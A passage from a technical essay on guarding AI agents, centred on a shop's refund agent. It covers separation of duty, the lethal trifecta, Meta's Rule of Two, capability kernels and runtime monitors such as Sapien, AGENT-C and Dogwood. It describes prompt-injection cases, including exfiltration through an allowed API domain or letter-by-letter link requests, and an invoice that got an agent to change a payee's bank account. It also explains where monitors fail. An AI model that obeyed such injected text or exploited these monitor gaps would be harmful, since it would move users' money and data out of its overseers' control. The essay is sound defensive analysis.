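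An ODD may also omit an important attribute because nobody thought of it. Tuan and Sanyal describe an agent that screened new customers of a Vietnamese bank in a trial run without real effects. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two people on a United Nations sanctions list because a faulty rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. An ODD of "new customers of this bank" would have included both people. A restrictive ODD would not have helped, because it excludes only values of attributes that are in the taxonomy.

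Uneven competence is the harder problem. A range is useful only if results at the tested points predict results at the points between them. Engineers who have tested a car's brakes at 40 and 60 kilometres an hour have physical reasons to expect an intermediate result at 50. They have no such reason to expect that an agent that handles late parcels and damaged parcels will handle a parcel that is both. Bensalem and colleagues point out that two texts can have almost the same wording but very different meanings, and that there is still no suitable measure of distance for what language models process. Without one, Christensen and colleagues' method works for amounts and dates but not for the text of a complaint.

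Wiesbrock's classes don't require a measure of distance, but they do require enough tests in each class. Three reasons, three languages and a choice between one item and several already make 18 classes. At 299 tests per class, the shop would have to run 5,382 tests and repeat them for every new model. With fewer tests, the overall average can look good even if the agent does badly in one class. If one request in 200 concerns a French order with several missing items, and the agent gets all of those wrong, it can still be right 99.5% of the time. A dishonest customer who discovers this can send only complaints of that kind.

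The objection therefore weakens what the shop can conclude about cases inside the ODD, especially if someone might be trying to deceive the agent, but it matters much less for cases outside it. Nobody has tested the agent on Polish complaints, and that is a good enough reason to pass them to a person, however unevenly the model performs.

### Intended purpose in EU law

The EU's AI Act has a legal counterpart to the ODD, called the "intended purpose". This is the use the provider has in mind for a system, "including the specific context and conditions of use", as described in the instructions for use, sales material and technical documentation. For high-risk systems, the instructions must also state how accurate the system was in tests and which foreseeable circumstances could make it dangerous or less accurate. Organisations that deploy a high-risk system must follow its instructions. If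 they change the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk, they take on the provider's duties.

Instructions that met these requirements in detail would contain most of an ODD. But the Act requires text that people can understand, not ranges that a program can check, and a provider can state a purpose far broader than the uses it has tested. Hsu and colleagues object that the Act classifies uses and prescribes procedures without measuring whether a deployed agent works reliably. The Act also requires human oversight without defining levels of autonomy.

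The high-risk duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules. Refunds are not on the list, so the shop would probably have no legal duty to write its ODD.

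## Conditions that depend on one another

Suppose an agent can have three features, and any two of them are safe together but all three are not. Each feature is either present or absent, so there are eight combinations, and seven of them are safe. Separate limits on each feature, like the ranges of a simple ODD, cannot allow exactly those seven. To exclude the unsafe combination, they must forbid at least one feature entirely. Each feature appears in four combinations, three of them safe, so the limits also exclude at least three safe combinations.

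If a designer bans one feature altogether, only the four combinations remain. Banning one pair of features leaves six. To keep all seven, the designer needs either a condition on all three features at once or a list of alternatives: the first feature is absent, or the second is, or the third is. Such lists can get long. If an agent may have at most five of ten features, the list needs 252 alternatives, one for each set of five.

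### Separation of duty

Businesses used conditions of this kind long before computers. Under separation of duty, a sensitive task requires more than one person, so that nobody can commit fraud alone. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, give the example of a purchase with four steps: ordering the goods, recording the invoice, checking the delivery and authorising payment. A company might require at least three people for the whole task and forbid whoever placed the order from authorising the payment. The shop's Rule 1 is a two-person version of separation of duty.

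Companies usually enforce this by making roles mutually exclusive, so that no user may belong to *t* or more of *m* roles. With *t* = *m* = 3, this is the "at most two of three" condition. Li and colleagues stress that exclusion is only a means of making enough people cooperate. If one role contains every permission for the task, excluding other roles achieves nothing. A program can quickly check whether users comply with the exclusions, but checking whether the exclusions force enough people to cooperate is coNP-complete. This means that no known method is fast in every case, though existing solvers often work well.

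Some systems only stop a user from activating two mutually exclusive roles in the same session. Li and colleagues consider this unsuitable for separation of duty. The user can log in twice and activate one role in each session. Even a permanent exclusion can fail over time. An employee who orders goods, loses that permission and then receives permission to pay can pay for their own order without holding both permissions at once. To prevent this, the system needs a record of past actions.

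*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) applies separation of duty to a team of five agents that pays a firm's suppliers. seL4 is a small operating system kernel with computer-checked security proofs, and programs on it can act only through capabilities. The approval agent holds a capability for the bank's "approve" function and the payment agent holds one for "pay", so neither can make a payment alone. The kernel attaches to each request a number that the caller cannot change, so the bank can identify which agent approved.

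But the approval agent can still approve a false invoice. Two employees would have to collude to get one paid, whereas two agents that run on the same model and read the same text may be fooled in the same way. A second agent is therefore a weaker safeguard than the second employee in Rule 1.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving an agent three features together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can use prompt injection to make an agent with all three fetch private data and send it out. Removing any one of the features prevents this theft. Willison's example is a tool server for the code-hosting site GitHub. The server could read public issues written by anyone, access private projects, and publish changes where outsiders could see them. He does not consider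 a filter that stops 95% of attacks good enough.

The hard part is making sure that a feature is really absent. Willison (2026) says external communication is usually the easiest to remove, and praises ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode for restricting outgoing requests. Other products have left gaps. Anthropic's Claude Cowork could contact only approved domains, but these included Anthropic's own programming interface, so an attacker could supply an access key and have the agent upload files to the attacker's account. In another attack, a web page led Claude through links one letter at a time, so that the addresses it requested spelled out the user's name.

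### The Rule of Two

The trifecta covers only data theft. An agent that deletes files on an attacker's instructions does harm without sending anything out. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) therefore widens the third feature. Until models can reliably resist prompt injection, an unsupervised agent should have at most two of these properties within a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
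- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

If the task requires all three, the agent needs human supervision or another reliable check. Meta's examples correspond to the three alternatives in the proof. A travel assistant has A and B, so a person confirms each booking. A research assistant has A and C, so it works in a sandbox without private data. An internal coding agent has B and C, so it reads only material from trusted authors.

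Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule but objected that Meta's diagram labelled the combination of A and C "safe", because untrusted text can trigger harmful changes even if the agent has no access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes every system that matters, so an agent without B can't change anything important. Meta then replaced "safe" with "lower risk" in the diagram.

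With this reply, the rule still holds, but it is harder to apply because B and C are no longer separate properties. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), for example, describes a simulation in which agents read one another's messages and had tools for committing crimes, but which contained no private data. The paper counts this as two of the three properties. On Ayzenberg's reading, all three would be present if whatever the crimes damage counts as a sensitive system.

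The exception for supervision is also less safe than it appears. Willison (2026) reports a study that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which 1,053 paid testers used its coding agent, Claude Code. During each session, the researchers replaced one request for approval with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The agent's "auto mode", which automatically decides which actions to allow, would have blocked 89% of these commands.

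In a separate test of auto mode with three recent models, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded. Willison wants more independent confirmation, and gives the example of a software package whose test instructions tell the agent to run a second, malicious package. His caution has a precedent in October 2025, when 14 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the defences had stopped nearly all attacks in their original tests, but the new attacks beat most of them over 90% of the time. Auto mode may supervise better than a tired employee does, but the 720 failed attempts do not yet justify ignoring the rule.

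The refund agent has all three properties, since it reads complaints, opens orders, and can pay money and send emails. The shop can weaken B by giving the agent a reference only to the complaining customer's order, which contains little that the customer does not already know. It can weaken C with fixed email texts and the €200 limit. Under the Rule of Two, each property is either present or absent, so these measures do not change the result. The rule is therefore more useful as a warning during design than as a measure of risk.

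### A team can break a rule that each agent keeps

In Alhindi's accounts team, every agent complies with the Rule of Two. The email agent reads suppliers' messages but has no access to records or payments. But it passes text to the invoice agent, which passes text to the coordinator, and the coordinator manages the bank's list of payees. Text also reaches the approval and payment agents through notes in a shared ledger.

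Alhindi's check draws an arrow from one agent to another wherever the first can pass text to the second. The team breaks the rule if untrusted text and private data can both travel along these arrows to the same agent, and that agent can change state or send something out. Four of the five agents fit this description.

To test this, Alhindi sent the team an invoice with a hidden request for any AI assistant to change the supplier's bank account. All the agents ran on GPT-4o mini, an old model. In 40 runs, the request reached the coordinator 23 times, and the coordinator changed the account 7 times. The attacker received no money because the approvals came before the change, but the next payment would have gone to the new account. Alhindi then replaced the email agent with a small program that extracted only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. In 40 more runs, no part of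 the request reached any agent. This solution can't work for the refund agent, which needs to read the complaint itself.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) uses three abilities to prove that abilities that are safe separately can be unsafe together. An agent with either of the first two is safe, but an agent with both gains the third, which is forbidden. A model in which each ability is unlocked by a single other ability cannot represent this, because the third requires both. Spera acknowledges that security researchers have known about this effect for decades.

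The more useful result is that a team is unsafe exactly when its combined abilities include a minimal unsafe set, meaning an unsafe set of abilities that becomes safe if any one of them is removed. Finding these sets can take very long in the worst case, but the shop could do it once and then check each new team quickly. The Rule of Two has only one such set, {A, B, C}. The method assumes that removing an ability never makes a team less safe. The fraud check violates this assumption, because a €120 refund that is acceptable while the check is running is unacceptable without it.

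### An approved refund during an outage

Rule 3 limits refunds to €50 when the fraud check is down. This means that either the fraud check must be up *or* the amount must be at most €50. Separate limits on the fraud check and the amount would have to either ban all refunds during outages or cap every refund at €50.

Engineers have the same problem with physical systems. For example, Christensen and colleagues note that a car's minimum turning radius depends on its speed, and an aircraft's landing speed depends on weather and visibility. They add that the common method of drawing an ODD as a convex shape cannot represent nonlinear relations, and that another, detailed framework cannot handle limits on combinations of parameters.

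Now suppose the agent requests a €300 refund while the fraud check is down, and Omar has approved it. Rule 1 as the shop wrote it only adds a requirement, so Rule 3 simply forbids the refund. But an employee could easily write Rule 1 as a permission, and then the two rules conflict:

- **P1:** allow refunds up to €200.
- **P2:** allow refunds above €200 that a second employee has approved.
- **F3:** forbid refunds above €50 while the fraud check is down.

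A request that matches no rule is denied. When a request matches both a permission and a prohibition, there are three common ways to resolve the conflict. Under forbid-overrides, which the Cedar policy language uses, any matching prohibition wins. Under permit-overrides, any matching permission wins. Under a priority order, the first matching rule decides.

| Request | Forbid-overrides | Permit-overrides | Order F3, P2, P1 | Order P2, F3, P1 |
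|---|---|---|---|---|
| €300, approved, check down | Deny | Allow | Deny | Allow |
| €120, no approval, check down | Deny | Allow | Deny | Deny |
| €300, approved, check up | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |

Permit-overrides makes F3 useless, because the prohibition could affect only requests that match no permission, and those fail anyway. The shop would have to add an outage condition to every permission.

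A shop might want a person's approval to replace the fraud check while unapproved refunds stay below €50. The order P2, F3, P1 achieves this, and so does forbid-overrides if the shop adds "unless a second employee has approved" to F3. The exception is then part of the rule, so nobody can change it by accident when they rearrange the list.

Whether the shop should make this exception depends on what Omar checked. If he only confirmed that the chair was broken, nobody has looked for fraud. The shop could record a manual fraud review as a separate fact and let only that lift the limit. Without such a review, forbid-overrides is the better default, because the shop can still pay a wrongly refused refund the next day but may not be able to recover one it wrongly paid. Permit-overrides makes sense where refusal is more dangerous, as when a doctor needs a patient's records in an emergency.

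Rules from different people can also conflict. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026), the data owner sets one policy and each agent has another, which may narrow the owner's policy but never widen it. An action has to satisfy both, so nobody needs to rank them.

### The three approaches compared

Capabilities, policy languages and ODDs can all express conditions that depend on one another, but they differ in who or what checks those conditions, and when.

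| Condition | Capabilities | Policy language | ODD |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Conditional limit:** at most €50 while the fraud check is down | The refund object contains the test and runs it before each payment. | The engine evaluates one `forbid` rule at each call. | The ODD lists two alternatives, each with its own ranges. Testers cover both before release, and a monitor can compare them with current conditions. |
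| **Mutual exclusion:** no agent may both read complaints and write free-text emails | The harness never gives one agent both references. An auditor can check this before the run. | The engine refuses the email if an attribute shows that the agent can read complaints. It checks at each call. | The ODD lists the tool combinations that testers tried. The shop compares its installed tools with the list at each release. |
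| **Shared budget:** €1,000 a day for all agents | All refund objects use one counter object, which subtracts each payment as it happens. | The harness keeps the total, and the engine compares it with the limit at each call. | An ODD sets no budget. It can state the daily volume that testers tried, which a monitor can compare with the current volume. |
| **Surroundings:** the complaint is in a tested language | The harness detects the language when a complaint opens, and withholds the refund object if necessary. | The harness supplies the language as an attribute, and the engine checks it at each call. | The ODD lists the languages. Testers cover them before release, and the harness checks each new complaint. |

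Capabilities are best at mutual exclusion, because no run-time rule is needed to block something the agent has no reference to. Alhindi tested this on two parts of the AgentDojo benchmark, again with GPT-4o mini. When the agent held capabilities only for the functions its task needed, the attack success rate fell from 48% to 7%, and the kernel refused 2,095 calls. These figures are a best case, because Alhindi took the list of functions from the benchmark's solutions. When there were no attacks, task completion fell from 68% to 58%, though the difference could be due to chance.

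All the attacks that still succeeded used functions the task needed, and about half used the payment function to send money to the attacker. These payments neither sent private data to an unauthorised destination nor triggered anything outside the agent's capabilities, although Odersky and colleagues write that a harmful injection must do one or the other. To stop such payments, the shop needs to restrict who can be paid, either with a policy rule or with a refund object that pays only the original customer.

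Shared budgets show what separate limits can cost. The shop could avoid a common counter by giving each of five agents €200 a day. The total could then never exceed €1,000, but one busy agent would run out while the others had money left. With two agents, the permitted pairs of amounts form a triangle, x + y ≤ 1,000, and the largest rectangle inside it covers half the area. With *n* agents, equal shares cover *n*!/*n*ⁿ of the permitted combinations, which is 22% for three agents and under 4% for five. (This counts all combinations equally, although some will be much more common than others.)

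Fixed shares make sense when the aim is to protect agents from one another. On seL4, processor time is also a capability. Each of Alhindi's agents has its own budget of 20 milliseconds per period, and a tool uses the budget of the agent that calls it. An agent that floods a shared tool with requests therefore uses up only its own time.

### Layering the three, and where the joins fail

A shop can use all three approaches in turn. When Ines opens a complaint, the harness compares it with the ODD and leaves it to her if nobody has tested such cases. Otherwise, it gives the agent references only to the order it concerns, and the gateway checks each call against the rules.

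In Bensalem and colleagues' design, each layer guarantees what the next one assumes. If three guarantees each hold with 99% probability, the chance that at least one fails is at most 3%, so all three hold at least 97% of the time, even if their failures are related. This calculation works for accidents but not for attackers, who can deliberately seek out the cases where a guarantee fails.

Their design also fits Rule 3 poorly, because Rule 3 depends on the state of the world and the design checks rules before observing it. The first layer would have to pass the conditional limit to the next layer, much as it passes speed caps for their care robot.

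Problems can arise wherever one layer relies on another. The gateway, for example, has to identify which agent is calling. In *If Agents Were Angels*, the platform attaches the agent's identity to each call, outside the arguments the agent writes. Otherwise, an agent could bypass its own narrower policy and do everything the data owner's policy allows.

A limit can also go unenforced because the developer of each layer assumes another layer enforces it. Suppose the harness's developer thinks the gateway tracks the daily refund total, while the author of the rules thinks the refund objects share a counter. Both parts can pass their own tests while the shop pays out €5,000 in a day. Wrongly blocking a refund is less harmful. If Omar's approval reaches the gateway but not the harness, the refund object still limits the refund to €200, and somebody complains.

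One layer may even give the agent power over another. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) excludes from its guarantee any policy that lets an agent change the policy itself. A coding agent with permission to edit every file in a project can change its own rules if they are stored in that project.

### How many combinations to test

Ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 combinations, and twenty have more than a million. A computer can evaluate a set of rules for all of them, but testing how a model behaves takes many runs per combination. As noted earlier, supporting a claim of 99% reliability takes 299 runs, so testing every combination of ten conditions to that standard would take 306,176 runs.

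Pairwise testing reduces this drastically. Testers choose a few combinations so that, for any two conditions, every pair of values occurs at least once. Six tests are enough for ten yes-or-no conditions, and eight for twenty. For the three parts of the lethal trifecta, four are enough:

| Test | Private data | Untrusted content | External communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes | yes |
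| 3 | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | no |

Any two columns contain all four pairs of "yes" and "no". But no test has all three features, so an agent could pass all four tests and still leak data as soon as it has all three.

Pairwise tests can also miss the conflict between Rules 1 and 3, which arises only if the refund exceeds €200, Omar has approved it, and the fraud check is down. A pairwise set might test a large approved refund with the check running, a large unapproved one during an outage, and a small approved one during an outage. Forbid-overrides and permit-overrides give the same result in all three cases, so the tests would not show which one the shop is using.

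With ten yes-or-no conditions, the shop needs twelve tests to cover every combination of values for any three of them. Those tests would catch both problems, but not every failure that needs four conditions at once. Each test also needs repeating. Alhindi's coordinator changed the supplier's account in 7 of 40 runs, and at that rate a single run would miss the problem 82.5% of the time and ten runs about 15% of the time. The shop can make better use of its runs by starting with the combinations named in its own rules, such as a large approved refund during an outage, and repeating those most often.

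## Rules about order and history

Rule 5 forbids a refund until the agent has read the order, then permits the same refund. Security researchers studied rules that depend on past actions long before AI agents existed, and their classic example comes from finance.

### The Chinese Wall

An analyst who has seen the confidential files of one bank should not advise a competitor. Brewer and Nash (1989), in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy*, turned this practice into rules that a computer can enforce. They group files by company, and companies into conflict-of-interest classes, such as banks and oil companies. An analyst may read a file if one of these conditions holds:

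- The analyst has already read files about the same company.
- The analyst has not yet read anything about any company in that class.

A new analyst can open any file. If she opens one about Bank A, she loses access to Bank B but can still choose among the oil companies. A colleague with the same job who starts with Bank B loses access to Bank A. No fixed access matrix can describe this rule, because each analyst's permissions depend on the files they have already opened.

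An agent that handles complaints for two competing shops would need a similar wall. The record of what a human analyst has read must last for years, because people can't forget on command. The harness can restart an agent with an empty input, so it may also clear the record of what the agent has read, but only if no notes, files or stored memories carry over from the previous run.

### Safety and liveness

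A trace is the sequence of actions and results in a run so far. The simplest rules about traces divide them into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and computer scientists distinguish two basic kinds:

- A **safety property** means that nothing bad ever happens. Every trace that breaks it has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair.
- A **liveness property** means that something good eventually happens. Every finite trace has some continuation that satisfies it.

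Rule 5 is a safety property because once the agent has refunded an order it hasn't read, nothing it does later can undo the violation. "Every customer who is owed a refund eventually gets one" is a liveness property because, however long a customer has waited, the refund may still come. Adding a 24-hour deadline would make it a safety property, since a missed deadline can't be undone.

Some monitors use this definition in the results they return. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) describes a monitor inside an operating system's kernel that returns "ok", "pending" or "violated", where "violated" means that no later events could bring the sequence so far back into line with the rule.

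### Schneider's argument

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, asked what a monitor can enforce if it watches a single run and can do nothing except stop it. His answer was that it can enforce only safety properties. The argument has three steps:

1. The monitor has information only about the current run, so it has to evaluate each trace separately. It cannot enforce a rule that compares several possible runs, as strict rules about data flow do.
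2. The monitor has no information about the future. If it lets a run continue, the trace so far must already be acceptable, because the run might end there.
3. To reject a trace, the monitor has to stop the run after finitely many steps. It bases that decision on the beginning alone, so it would reject every other continuation of the same beginning too.

Every trace that breaks the rule therefore has a beginning that no continuation can repair, which is the definition of a safety property.

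The limit applies to agents. A monitor can stop the refund agent from paying too much, but stopping an agent that pays too little doesn't get the customer any money. *Tether* (2026), which presents a monitor for coding agents, cites Schneider's result as a limit on its own method. Tiffany and colleagues describe a similar gap in Sapien, Google's policy engine. If injected text causes an agent to abandon its task, the agent makes no forbidden call, so Sapien does nothing.

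### Monitors that edit the run

Most agent monitors refuse a single call and let the agent try again, rather than stopping the whole run. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Edit Automata*, studied monitors that can suppress single actions, insert actions of their own, or do both. They called monitors that can do both edit automata, and showed that these can enforce some rules that are not safety properties.

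Suppose the shop wants every refund to be followed by a confirmation email. This is a liveness property, because a refund that has no email yet may still get one. A monitor that can only stop the agent has no good time to do so, because stopping it right after the refund would prevent the email and break the rule. An edit automaton can hold the refund back until the agent requests the email, then carry out both. If the agent never requests the email, the refund never happens and the rule still holds.

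Delaying an action works only if the agent can continue without its result. A monitor could delay a refund for a minute, but if it delayed the agent's request to read an order, the model would have nothing to base its next step on. Insertion is similarly limited, because a monitor can send a confirmation with fixed text but cannot supply a fair decision on a complaint that the agent has ignored.

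### Events that a monitor can only observe

Schneider assumed that a monitor can prevent any event by stopping the program. Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2013), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, pointed out that some events don't come from the program. For example, a monitor can observe the clock reaching midnight but can't prevent it. They distinguish controllable events from events that are only observable. A monitor that works by preventing events can enforce a safety property only if an event it can only observe never turns an acceptable trace into a violation.

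The shop's Rule 3 forbids starting a refund above €50 while the fraud check is down. The monitor can enforce this by refusing the refund, since the failure of the fraud check breaks no rule by itself. A stricter version might forbid having a refund above €50 in progress when the check fails. If the check failed while the bank was processing a €120 refund, the failure alone would break the rule, and no monitor could prevent it.

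The 24-hour deadline has the same problem, because time passes whatever the monitor does. A monitor that can insert actions could pay the refund itself shortly before the deadline, if it had reliable information about who was owed what. Counting steps instead of hours also helps. *Agentproof* (2026) includes a rule form requiring one action to follow another within a given number of steps. If those steps are all tool calls, a monitor can refuse every call except the required one as the limit approaches. The agent may still give up, but it cannot make any other call.

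Whether an agent's action is controllable can depend on how developers connect the monitor. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, a 2026 design for monitoring different agent systems, includes "observation events", which report an activity without holding it back. Refunds are controllable if the refund agent's harness waits for the monitor's decision, but not if the monitor only reads the payment service's log, because each refund appears there too late to be blocked.

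### An automaton for Rule 5

An automaton is a machine with a set of states and rules for moving between them. For Rule 5, the monitor runs one small automaton for each order number. Every order starts as "unread":

| State of the order | Event | Response | New state |
|---|---|---|---|
| unread | the agent reads the order and learns that the customer paid *p* | – | *p* left |
| unread | the agent requests a refund | refuse | unread |
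| *r* left | the agent reads the order again | – | *r* left |
| *r* left | the agent requests a refund of *a*, and *a* ≤ *r* | allow | *r* − *a* left |
| *r* left | the agent requests a refund of *a*, and *a* > *r* | refuse | *r* left |

The first row uses the result of the read, not the request, because a failed read tells the agent nothing and only the result contains the sum paid. In one trace, the agent reads order 5512 and then refunds it:

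| Event | Response | Monitor's record afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| read 5512: customer paid €120 | – | 5512: €120 left |
| refund €120 on 5512 | allow | 5512: €0 left |

In another, it reads two orders and mixes them up:

| Event | Response | Monitor's record afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| read 5512: customer paid €120 | – | 5512: €120 left |
| read 5513: customer paid €60 | – | 5512: €120 left; 5513: €60 left |
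| refund €120 on 5513 | refuse | unchanged |

To block the last refund, the monitor has to store each sum with its order. If it recorded only that the agent had read some order, it would allow the refund. Keeping the order numbers and sums in two separate lists would also allow it, because 5513 and €120 both appear in the trace.

The automaton is also stricter than Rule 5 as the shop wrote it. Taken literally, the rule lets the agent refund €120 twice on a €120 order, because neither refund exceeds what the customer paid. The automaton prevents this by subtracting each refund from the amount that can still be refunded. The order record still shows €120 after a refund, so reading it again must not reset the remaining amount. For the same reason, the shop has to keep the remaining amount after the complaint is closed, or a new complaint about the same order would start from €120 again.

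### A counter for Rule 4

To enforce Rule 4, the monitor only has to store one number, the total *t* that all agents have refunded that day. It allows a refund of *a* if *t* + *a* ≤ 1,000, and then adds *a* to *t*. At midnight it sets *t* back to zero. The monitor can't prevent midnight, but this is harmless here because a new day only allows more refunds. If amounts are in whole euros, the monitor is an automaton with 1,001 states, which is too many to draw practically.

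*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* describes a 2026 system for supervising tool calls that keeps a history of events, a table of named values and a set of counters. These records cover what both rules need, except that the system keeps them separately for each session and Rule 4 needs a total for the whole shop.

A refund must pass every rule before any record changes. Suppose the agent mistakenly requests a €400 refund on an unread order three times. Rule 5 blocks each request, but if the Rule 4 counter had already added the first two, it would be at €800 even though the shop had paid nothing. Adding a refund to the counter only after the payment service confirms it is worse, because several requests sent at the same moment can all pass.

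### Sapien's language

For each new task, Sapien has a language model write a policy from the user's request and the tools' documentation before the agent starts. These policies describe permitted sequences of calls, using the notation of regular expressions, a standard way to describe patterns in text:

- `a . b` allows `a` and then `b`.
- `a + b` allows one or the other.
- `a*` allows `a` any number of times, including none.
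- `a || b` requires both, and their steps may alternate in any order.

A call can also store its arguments and result in a variable, and later calls can refer to it. If Ines asks for a refund on order 5512, a Sapien policy could be:

```
read_order(order=5512)@o .
    issue_refund(order=5512, amount=PREDICATE(within_paid))

def within_paid(amount):
    return 0 < amount <= o.result["paid"]
```

`@o` stores the record of the read, and the function `within_paid` compares the proposed refund with the sum in that record. This policy enforces Rule 5 for one order and allows only one refund. Sapien accepts a call if the trace, including that call, is the beginning of some permitted sequence.

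**Deferred sub-policies.** Some requests don't contain enough information for a complete policy. If a user writes "Do the tasks on my TODO list at todo.io/bob", Sapien at first permits only fetching that page:

```
get_page(url="todo.io/bob")@todo . defer(gen_todo)
```

The `defer` marks a gap. After the agent fetches the page, Sapien has the model write a policy for the tasks listed there and fills the gap with it. Anyone who can edit the page can therefore influence what the agent may do. Tiffany and colleagues argue that the user has chosen to delegate the instructions to the page, as if its text were part of the request. This argument is reasonable for a private list, but less so for a notice that a stranger wrote.

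**Questions for a model.** Code cannot check whether an email faithfully summarises a document. A policy can ask a language model such a question, and the model receives only the two texts and answers yes or no. Injected text may trick the model into a false "yes", but the answer can only narrow what the rest of the policy allows, so an attacker still can't change the recipient.

**Active configurations.** The same call may fit a policy in more than one way. Tiffany and colleagues give the example of an agent that must forward an invoice from the company Acme and answer a question from Bob. Each subtask is a search followed by an action, and the agent may alternate between the subtasks. When the agent searches for "Bob", the search could belong to either subtask, so Sapien keeps both possibilities. Each possibility, called a configuration, combines a position in the policy with the values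 stored so far.

| Call | Active configurations afterwards |
|---|---|
| search for "Bob" | two: the search belongs to the invoice task, or to the reply task |
| search for "Acme" | two: the second search belongs to whichever task the first does not |
| forward message 9 | one: the search for "Acme" belongs to the invoice task |
| reply to message 7 | the same one, with both tasks complete |

The third call settles the question because only the search for "Acme" found an invoice that the policy allows the agent to forward. Sapien allows a call if any active configuration permits it, so the agent doesn't have to say which subtask it is working on.

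### Testing Sapien against a hijacked agent

Most security tests plant an injection and count how often the agent obeys it, so the result depends on both the strength of the policy and the model's own resistance. Tiffany and colleagues instead assume that the attacker controls the agent completely, and ask whether the policy permits any sequence of calls that achieves the attacker's goal. They trust only the model that writes the policy, and only as long as it works from text the attacker cannot change. They also assume that every yes-or-no question to a model gets the answer the attacker wants.

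For each case, an automatic check first tests whether the policy forbids a tool that the attack needs. A second check replays known attack sequences, if there are any. A model then searches for an attack that the policy permits, and the researchers decide the remaining cases by hand. For comparison, they use an allowlist, which either permits a tool for the whole task or forbids it.

| Test | Attack cases | Ruled out by allowlist | Ruled out by Sapien |
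|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, four models | 949 for each model | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 212 | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| Toolathlon, 20 tasks, four models | 40 for each model | 22.5–35.0% | 62.5–85.0% |

Toolathlon has longer tasks and over 600 tools. It includes no attacks, so the researchers wrote attacker goals that misuse the tools each task needs, such as turning a candidate's rejection into a strong recommendation to hire. An allowlist is nearly useless against these attacks. But the comparison doesn't show how much the history contributes, because the allowlist also lacks conditions on arguments. Progent, which has such conditions but keeps no history, would have been a more informative baseline.

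Over 80% of the attacks that remained possible on each benchmark depended on the meaning of a text, usually one the agent wrote. On AgentDojo, 36% of them tried to make the agent include a certain sentence in its answer, which Sapien can't prevent because it requires no tool call. On Toolathlon, another 16% were possible because the model wrote a looser policy than it could have in the policy language, for example by permitting changes to a whole folder instead of one file.

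Sapien slightly reduced the number of tasks that agents completed. On AgentDojo, agents with Sapien completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks than agents without a policy, depending on the model. On the 20-task part of Toolathlon, they completed 43 of 80 runs, compared with 45 without a policy. Some failures came from wrong guesses about the data, such as a policy that used the name "London Luxury Hotel" where the database had "London Luxury".

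With Sapien, though, the average task on the full Toolathlon took 679 seconds instead of 548, mostly because of the time needed to write the policy. But on tasks that agents completed both with and without Sapien, they needed about 20% fewer steps with it, possibly because the policy also served as a plan.

### AGENT-C: checking calls while the model writes them

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents AGENT-C, a system in which developers write fixed rules about the order of an agent's calls. `Before` requires an earlier call, `After` requires a later one, and both can compare the calls' arguments. In one example, the agent may open a customer's order only after looking up the customer by email, and only if the result matches the order's owner. Rules can also query stored data, for example to check whether a refund would go to the original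 payment method.

AGENT-C adds each proposed call to the trace and uses an SMT solver to check whether the extended trace still satisfies the rules. If it doesn't, the model has to produce another call. When AGENT-C has access to the model's internal probabilities, it can go back to the start of the call and choose different words. With commercial models, it has to ask for the whole call again.

An `After` rule cannot force the agent to act, in line with Schneider's result. Suppose a rule requires the agent to close every file it opens. When the agent tries to finish, AGENT-C checks whether the trace may end there. If a file is still open, the session ends with an error instead of a normal result, and the file may stay open.

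Tests used the airline and shop tasks of τ-bench, an earlier version of the benchmark on which Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard:

| Model | Rules followed, without → with AGENT-C | Tasks completed, without → with AGENT-C |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% → 100% | 71.8% → 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% → 100% | 66.1% → 70.6% |

As with LeanGuard, the perfect score follows from the design. The rise in completed tasks is more interesting, but part of it comes from the definition, because Kamath and colleagues count a task as completed only if the agent also followed the rules. With models that anyone can download, average rule-following was 38% without a guard, 82% with AgentSpec and 100% with AGENT-C.

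A perfect score also depends on the rules being right. The shop in the benchmark allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the customer's account. AGENT-C's condition accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card", which would include somebody else's card unless the refund tool makes its own check.

### Dogwood: Amazon's event histories

Marc Brooker, Joseph Tassarotti and Jean-Baptiste Tristan at AWS released Dogwood, which extends Cedar to cover past actions, in August 2026. It is based on metric first-order temporal logic, which can express when events happened and compare the values in them. Basin and colleagues have worked on monitors for this kind of logic for over a decade.

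The gateway records an event for each permitted request, another when the tool returns a result, and an error event if a call fails or a policy denies it. In simplified form, the first half of Rule 5 looks like this:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
when temporal {
    formerly within 24h Action::"read_order"::response{
        eventResource: resource,
        input.order: context.input.order
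    }
};
```

The condition holds if the agent successfully read the same order within the past 24 hours. A complete version would also compare the refund with the amount paid. Other operators count events, add up amounts, or require that something has not happened since an earlier event. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* uses this last kind of operator to make an approval valid for a single transfer. Rule 1 needs it too, because otherwise Omar's approval of one €350 refund might cover a second one.

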